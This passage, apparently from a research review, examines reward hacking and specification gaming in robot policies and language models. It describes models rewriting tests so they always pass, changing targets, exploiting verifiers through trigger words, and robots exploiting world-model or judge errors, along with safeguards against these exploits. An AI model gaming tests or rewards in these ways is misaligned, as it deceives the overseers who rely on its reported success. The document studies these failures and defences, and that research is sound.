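The scarcity of reports is only weak evidence that distant exploits are rare, because simulation experiments often measure success with the same test that supplied the reward. An exploit of that test raises the reported success rate, and researchers notice it only if they watch the robot or measure something else. Researchers discovered pushcut because they looked at how the robot moved objects.

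Running a policy on a physical robot provides a more independent check, since a trick that relies on faulty simulator physics should fail there. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained a policy in simulation and tested it on four tasks with physical arms. Average success on the arms rose from 17.5% to 38.5% after reinforcement learning, which means much of what the policy had learned was real skill. In bowl stacking, success rose from 40.6% to 75.8% in simulation and from 38% to 70% on the physical robot. In cup placement, it rose from 77.3% to 94.2% in simulation but only from 2% to 10% on the physical robot. The policy had transferred just as badly on that task before reinforcement learning, which points to a general mismatch between simulator and reality. The physical tests did not include any task in which the researchers had reported pushing.

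The control condition in Luo and colleagues' study is the closest thing to a robot study that looked for gaming and found none. Training on the simulator's own measurement barely changed the wrong-object rate. But the share of all attempts that opened the upper drawer further, including those that completed the task, rose by 5.0 points (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 9.6). The reward depended only on the middle drawer, so the policy had no reason to leave the upper one alone. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether the designers cared about the upper drawer.

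Even this experiment could have missed an entirely different trick, unless the trick affected one of the measured outcomes.

### Inherited and discovered exploits in language models

Language-model researchers have tested more directly whether reward training discovers new exploits or amplifies ones the starting model already performs. The larger the share that comes from the starting model, the more reason there is to expect that demonstrations without exploits will limit specification gaming in robots.

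EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* is encouraging for defenders of pretraining. The nonprofit research group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, ranging from inserting a particular comment to altering the inputs from which a test computes its expected answers. The problem descriptions even hinted at the exploits. The group then trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models on the faulty tests.

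EleutherAI tried many training setups and found that the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between results on the faulty and secure tests grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the faulty tests missed. EleutherAI doesn't state whether training included a KL penalty, so it's unclear how much the starting models accounted for the slow learning of hacks.

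The models were able to find some new exploits. After supervised training on examples of 13 exploit types, a larger Qwen model and OpenAI's GPT-OSS model each found about 35% of 13 new types when asked to look for them. Without that request, the GPT-OSS model still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but the Qwen model did so in fewer than 5%. A model may therefore be able to perform an exploit but rarely try it. In robots, a low base rate of exploits more often occurs because the robot doesn't make the required movements at all.

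*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares discovered and inherited hacking in one environment. A model must combine several numbers to reach a target, and it returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. It can earn the reward by solving the problem, but also by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the model solved the original problem.

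The researchers first trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning. Two learned to hack, and the other six got better at the real task. They then trained those six to imitate about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% were hacks. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six hacked at rates of 80–90%. The published training settings list no KL coefficient for any of these runs.

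The six primed models had all resisted hacking before, so two out of six is a rise from zero, not from two out of eight. Khalifa and colleagues also removed the hacked solutions, about 190 examples, from the imitation data for one of the two models and repeated the training. Its hacking rate then stayed near zero, and it solved more problems honestly than under any other remedy they tried.

Priming didn't affect every model this way. Two of the primed models hacked less than 20% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B almost never did. In a separate experiment with 2,000 examples, raising the share of hacks from 5% to 20% made three smaller models start hacking earlier and two of them hack more often.

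The exploit discovered without priming also differed from the inherited one. In all of its hacks, an unprimed model with 3 billion parameters changed the target to a number it could reach, while a primed model with 7 billion parameters nearly always rewrote the test. In one published example, the smaller model tries several combinations, fails to reach 57, and changes the target to 175 because one of its attempts had that value. This looks more like a failed honest attempt than a strategy far removed from one, much as a robot's push might begin as a failed grasp.

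These results partly support both positions. Most of the models didn't find the exploit, although they could read and edit the test. But two found it without any bad examples from the researchers. Clean demonstrations reduce the risk, but robot developers can lose that benefit if they add the robot's own attempts to the imitation data. Khalifa and colleagues got hacked examples because they kept every solution that passed the faulty test. A robot's success classifier can let bad attempts into the data in the same way.

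Other experiments supply the exploit more openly. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes the exploit to models, either in the prompt or in synthetic documents used in earlier training. Such experiments can show that reinforcement learning amplifies hacking, but not that a model would have found the exploit on its own.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, describes clearer cases of discovery. In one, a language model that judged math answers could be led to accept empty ones, and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. The sampling calculation would explain this split if the runs differed only in whether they encountered the error early enough, but other random differences could also explain it. In a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the damage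 depended on the product of how often the model initially produced the trigger word and how much reward it gained by doing so. A verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi don't list KL settings for these runs.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies vision-language models, which are closer to VLA policies. When the researchers rewarded a model only for the format of its answers to questions about charts, its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting value, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Across several reward designs, the increases in reward came disproportionately from answers that a more reliable check rejected. These results show that reinforcement learning strengthened such behavior, but not whether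 the starting model ever produced it.

### Exploits that work on many tasks

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied whether an exploit that works on one problem spreads to others, using a very small language model that multiplied single-digit numbers. The task had only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so the probability of every answer could be calculated exactly. The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, and in others it was the same for all 64.

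Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the answers that earned reward. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem. When the same wrong answer earned reward on every problem, the share after training averaged 16.0%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. With GRPO, which samples answers as most real training does, the share fell by 10 points when each wrong answer earned reward on only one problem and rose by 66 points when the same one earned reward on all of them.

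This happens because one network handles all the problems. Rewarding an answer on one problem makes it more probable on the others too, and rejecting it makes it less probable. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems on which an answer was accepted no longer mattered.

The main runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test with wrong answers that worked on only one problem, Li, Pandey and Chen raised the penalty's coefficient to 0.3. The share of these wrong answers then stayed at its starting value, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserved inherited errors that training would otherwise have removed, as the exponential tilt predicts for answers that earn equal reward.

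This could help explain why EleutherAI's models learned to hack so slowly. Each of the 26 exploits worked only with a matching verifier, whereas rewriting the test in Countdown-Code worked on every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen offer a similar explanation for other conflicting results but haven't tested it on larger models. They also planted the wrong answers during supervised training, so their experiment examines what happens after a model has an exploit, not how it finds one.

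If the same mechanism operates in robots, training one policy on many tasks should suppress tricks that work only in a particular scene, but it could spread a trick that works almost everywhere, such as placing the gripper between the camera and the object. The policy would also have more chances to find such a trick, since it would only need to find it on one task.

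## Whether short training budgets are a lasting limit

A policy that trains for eighty episodes will almost certainly not encounter a one-in-a-million exploit. Whether this protection lasts depends on why robot training has been so short.

Training budgets on physical robots are short mostly for practical reasons. Someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, watch for accidents and often record whether the robot succeeded. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also mentions the risk of damaging the hardware. PPO and GRPO add to the burden because they learn from attempts by the current policy, so every update needs a fresh batch. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the large robot installations built for such training can't yet run these algorithms at scale. All of these obstacles would disappear if robots could practice with little human labor or risk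 of damage.

### How long robots and language models train

In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained VLA policies inside a world model, without any physical practice. The table compares their budget with several others.

| Training run | Where the policy practiced | Amount of reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Physical robot | 19 minutes of data on average |
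| Liang and colleagues | Physical robot | About 40 minutes per task |
| Yang and colleagues | Physical robot | 2 to 4 hours per task |
| Luo and colleagues | Simulator | 5,040 episodes |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulator | About 42 hours on one graphics processor |
| Wang, Yu and colleagues | World model | About 2 days on eight graphics processors |
| Olmo 3 Think, a language model | Text | Almost 4 weeks on 220 graphics processors |

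Training took 42 processor-hours for Liu and colleagues' policy, about 380 for the world-model run, and almost 148,000 for Olmo 3 Think. The language model used nearly 400 times as many processor-hours as the world-model run and about 3,500 times as many as Liu and colleagues' policy. These ratios are only a rough comparison of computation because the processors differ. Part of the gap probably reflects the small size of academic projects. A company with a good simulator could train a robot policy for weeks.

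Good simulators are hard to build, though, because engineers have to model the robot and its surroundings, and the simulated physics never quite matches real physics. A world model learns from recordings instead.

### How world models make practice cheap

In these experiments, the policy takes an image as input and outputs a chunk of eight actions. The world model generates the eight frames it predicts will follow, and the policy uses the last of them to produce its next chunk. This repeats until the episode ends. A separate network then classifies the generated video as a success or a failure.

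The world model of Jiang and colleagues generates 23 frames per second, so an attempt of 512 frames takes about 22 seconds. That is only about twice as fast as their physical robots, which recorded ten frames per second. The larger advantages are that nobody has to reset a scene and that more processors can run more attempts.

At that speed, generating video for a million episodes would take about 6,200 hours. If one processor can sustain that speed, the 220 processors that trained Olmo 3 Think could finish in little more than a day, not counting the computation for the policy itself. Over a million episodes, a policy would have a 63% chance of encountering an exploit that has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in each episode.

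Published experiments are far smaller. *VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than 400 updates, Chen, Liu and colleagues used 200, and Wang, Yu and colleagues used 50 or fewer. But these are choices about computing time, which developers can change much more easily than the hours a person can spend resetting a robot.

The world model still needs recordings of real attempts. Jiang and colleagues tested how much such recordings improve a policy on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with suites of ten tasks each, using the simulator in place of the real world. Each method received 2,500 recorded attempts per suite. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these attempts raised average success from 40.5% to 44.6%. Using the attempts to train a world model, then training the policy inside it, raised success to 69.5%.

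Wang, Yu and colleagues needed even less task-specific data. They adapted a pretrained world model to a physical arm using about four hours of recordings of a person freely moving objects. They trained the policy on three demonstrations of each of four new tasks, then did all the reward training in the world model. The policy's success rate rose from 50.0% to 71.7%, with 30 physical trials per task. The same world model can be used for many tasks, so the amount of reward training no longer depends on how long people are willing to run the robot.

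### Success that exists only in the video

Training in a world model gives the policy a new kind of error to exploit, because an action can look successful in the generated video but fail on a real robot. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the generated video shows a firm grasp, but the robot misses the object when it executes the same commands.

Errors in a world model's predictions can grow for two reasons. Each generated frame becomes input for the next prediction, so a small mistake early in the video can become a large one later. The policy also changes during training and begins to take actions that were rare in the world model's data. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, lists typical errors, such as objects passing through each other, teleporting or disappearing. It recommends testing whether a policy can exploit these errors, rather than relying only on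 how accurate the video looks.

According to *VLAW*, world models tend to be overoptimistic because most of their training data shows successful demonstrations. *WMPO* (2025) warns that a world model trained only on expert demonstrations can't simulate failures. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) finds the problem especially pronounced for near misses, where a small movement error makes the robot fail.

Slightly misplaced grasps are among the most common behaviors of a pretrained policy, and a world model may predict success when such a grasp would fail. This weakens the premise that exploits lie far from the demonstrations.

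*DreamTrue* (2026) provides numbers, although it used world models to evaluate policies, not to train them. Given the actions of four VLA policies on three two-armed tasks, the baseline world models followed the line

$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{true success} + 0.087.$$

At a true success rate of 10%, the line predicts an apparent success rate of about 18%, so at least 44% of the apparent successes must be false. At a true rate of 80%, it predicts 82%, so the minimum is 3%. The problem is therefore worst for weak policies, which developers most want to improve. Retraining the world model to follow the robot's actions more faithfully reduced the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

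When a policy moves from the world model to a physical robot, exploits of errors in the judge can be harder to detect than exploits of errors in the generated video. If the policy has learned a grasp that works only in the video, the robot will visibly drop the object. If it has learned to block the judge's view, the trick may work just as well on the physical robot, and an evaluation that uses the same judge won't detect it.

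### Shorter predictions and an updated world model

Jiang and colleagues tried to make exploitation harder in two ways. First, they shortened the world model's predictions. For each task, they chose a moment when the starting policy typically got into trouble and began some practice attempts from recorded frames just before it. In those attempts, the model didn't have to generate the whole approach before the decisive contact, so fewer errors could accumulate.

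Second, they updated the world model to match the policy. They trained the first version on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy and let the policy practice in it. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, trained the world model on those as well, and used it for the rest of the policy's training.

On two LIBERO suites, the starting policy succeeded 50.0% of the time, and training with both safeguards, the shortened attempts and the second round of recordings, raised this to 82.5%. Success was 79.7% without the shortened attempts and 75.8% without the second round of recordings. Some of the second drop came from having less data, so the researchers also trained a world model on 2,500 attempts by the starting policy. That version reached 77.5%, and the remaining five-point gap from 82.5% is due to which policy produced the recordings.

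The training curves support the same explanation. Before the update, success in the world model kept rising while success in the simulator lagged, and the gap narrowed afterwards. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many of the apparent successes were false.

These results partly support the reasoning behind a KL penalty. The world model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the behavior the model had been trained on, as one would expect if reward errors grow with distance. But *WoVR* uses only clipping in its training objective, with no KL penalty. It updates the world model as the policy changes, which can correct some of the errors without keeping the policy close to its earlier behavior.

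A robot can still learn long tasks when the world model's predictions are kept short. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *WoVR+* that every world model they tested, including their own, became less accurate over the first 200 frames. They divided a phone-packing task into four stages, started practice attempts at the beginning of each stage, and rewarded the completion of that stage. Success at the whole task on a physical robot rose from 30% to 75%.

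### Checking whether a success happens twice

The video generator used by Wang, Yu and colleagues starts from random noise, so the same actions can produce different videos. When the judge classifies a video as a success, their dual-noise check generates a second video from the same actions with new noise. If the judge classifies the second video as a failure, the attempt no longer affects the policy. GRPO compares attempts in groups of eight, and if the check rejects more than two in a group, the whole group is discarded.

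Without the check, average success across four suites fell from 52.3% to 49.4% when the world model had no data from the tasks, and from 57.1% to 54.5% when it had one demonstration of each. Each average comes from 2,000 test episodes, so the margin of error on these differences is about three points. But success was higher with the check in all eight comparisons of individual suites, so it probably helps a little. The gains were largest, at five to six points, on the suite of long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate.

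The paper doesn't report how many successes the check rejected or how many were false, but it does report how reliable the judge, an off-the-shelf vision-language model, was on about 10,000 recorded attempts per suite. On the suite that tests new goals, only 61.1% of the judge's success reports were correct, so about four in ten reported successes would have been false even if the world model had made no mistakes. Training with this judge still raised success on that suite from 52.2% to 60.2%.

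Reward training with a less reliable success classifier made the policy worse. The researchers trained this classifier on one demonstration per task and used it without the dual-noise check. In the world model that had not been trained on the tasks, average success fell from 43.4% before reward training to 31.7% after it, with declines on every suite. The starting policy had been trained on a large set of related tasks as well as the new demonstrations, so pretraining didn't prevent the decline. Reward training used no KL penalty and sampled actions at a high temperature of 1.6. The paper attributes the decline to the classifier, which was trained only on expert demonstrations and misclassified the policy's less tidy attempts. It is unclear whether the policy learned a particular exploit.

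The dual-noise check can only detect errors that vary with the noise. If a sequence of actions appears to succeed in 20% of generated videos, it passes both tests 4% of the time. But a sequence that appears to succeed in every video always passes, even if it would never work on a real robot. Long training under this check could therefore favor actions that exploit errors the world model makes consistently.

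### Reducing the reward for unreliable videos

Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a network to estimate how unfaithful each eight-frame clip is. For its training data, they generated videos from recorded actions and compared them with what had actually happened, looking at objects, depth, movement and image quality. During reward training, the network's estimate $H$ reduces the reward $R$:

$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

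where $\alpha$ controls the size of the reduction.

People who inspected 50 generated clips judged 18 of them to be hallucinated. This high rate doesn't measure false success, because a clip can distort the scene without changing whether the task appears complete. The network ranked a hallucinated clip above a faithful one 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance, so image sharpness is a poor guide to whether the predicted events would happen.

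After 200 updates, success without this safeguard was 69.2% on one suite, compared with 77.2% with it, and 49.6% on another, compared with 52.2%. On the third suite, success was higher without it, at 64.0% compared with 61.6%. A stronger reduction raised success on the third suite to 66.2%, but the researchers found that setting by comparing success rates in the simulator, which a developer may not be able to do for a physical task.

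HaWMPO's published objective also includes a KL penalty. It is unclear whether the penalty was active in the runs without the safeguard, because those runs' final results are identical to those listed for a version of *WoVR*, whose objective has no KL penalty.

The three studies used different tasks and starting policies, so the averages below are only comparable within a row.

| Safeguard | Success before reward training | With the safeguard | Without it |
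|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened attempts (Jiang and colleagues) | 50.0% | 82.5% | 79.7% |
| Updated world model, same amount of data (Jiang and colleagues) | 50.0% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Dual-noise check, tasks new to the world model (Wang, Yu and colleagues) | 43.4% | 52.3% | 49.4% |
| Dual-noise check, one demonstration per task (Wang, Yu and colleagues) | 43.4% | 57.1% | 54.5% |
| Reduced reward for unreliable clips (Chen, Liu and colleagues) | 48.7% | 63.7% | 60.9% |

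Policies trained without one of these safeguards still improved considerably, which is some evidence that world-model errors slowed learning more than they corrupted it. However, a policy can exploit some errors and still improve overall, and none of these experiments counted false successes as training progressed. The runs were also short, so they are weak evidence of what would happen after a million attempts.

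### Keeping the policy near its prior

*Towards VLA-Dreamer* (Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter, 2026) explicitly proposes using pretraining to protect against world-model errors. A VLA policy would be trained inside a model that predicts the output of the policy's own vision encoder instead of a full video. The reward would depend on how close the predicted outcome is to an image of the goal. Keeping the predictions short and the policy near its pretrained prior is meant to limit both accumulated errors and their exploitation.

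Mastouri Kashani and colleagues reason that the policy can already do the tasks approximately, so reward training only has to refine its movements. This suits a world model, which should be most accurate for actions like those in its training data. But the proposal doesn't specify a penalty to keep the policy near its prior, and it remains untested. They say their next step is to train the world model.

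*VLA-RFT* comes closest to a working version of this idea. Li, Ding and colleagues kept a small imitation term during reward training and rewarded the policy when the generated video resembled a successful recording frame by frame. A bizarre movement would earn little unless the world model generated a normal-looking video for it. Neither the prior nor the recording offers much protection against near misses, because a grasp that is off by a centimeter stays close to both.

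### Stopping early

If developers can no longer count on short budgets, they can still stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiment, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping. With either method, developers need to know when the true outcome stops improving, and they can't tell this from the reward.

Two of the world-model studies include a case where stopping training earlier would have helped. On the LIBERO suite with new objects, Wang, Yu and colleagues trained a policy without the dual-noise check. Its success rate was 53.2% after 10 updates but 46.0% after 20, about where it had started. On the same suite, Chen, Liu and colleagues trained a policy without their safeguard, and its success rate reached 54.2% after 120 updates but fell to 49.6% after 200. Both peaks were higher than the final results with the safeguards, although differences of this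 size could partly be luck.

No single stopping point would have worked for every suite. Stopping after 120 updates would have avoided a 4.6-point drop on the new objects in the second study, but it would have missed a 4.6-point gain on the suite with new arrangements, where success was still rising.

Wang, Yu and colleagues stopped training on the new objects after 20 updates because of the judge's verdicts, not the true outcome. Longer runs tended to produce groups in which the judge accepted all eight attempts, which gave GRPO no differences in reward to learn from. They don't say in which world models this happened. In the world model that had never seen these tasks, true success was below 50% when training stopped, so groups of eight real successes should have been rare.

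In these experiments, the LIBERO simulator could report the true outcome after any number of updates. On a physical robot, a developer has to run trials to measure it. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 54.2% to 49.6% would require about 1,850 trials before the drop and as many after it. At half a minute per trial, each set of trials would take more than 15 hours, far longer than the physical training runs that made robot budgets look short.

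Measuring success alone isn't enough, either. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, success and wrong-drawer openings increased together, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have seen no reason to stop training.

In its second round of recordings, *WoVR* uses 1,000 attempts to update the world model. If people label the outcomes, the same attempts can also show how often the policy really succeeds, to within about three percentage points. They can also reveal exploits, provided the labels distinguish a robot that did the task from one that did something similar.
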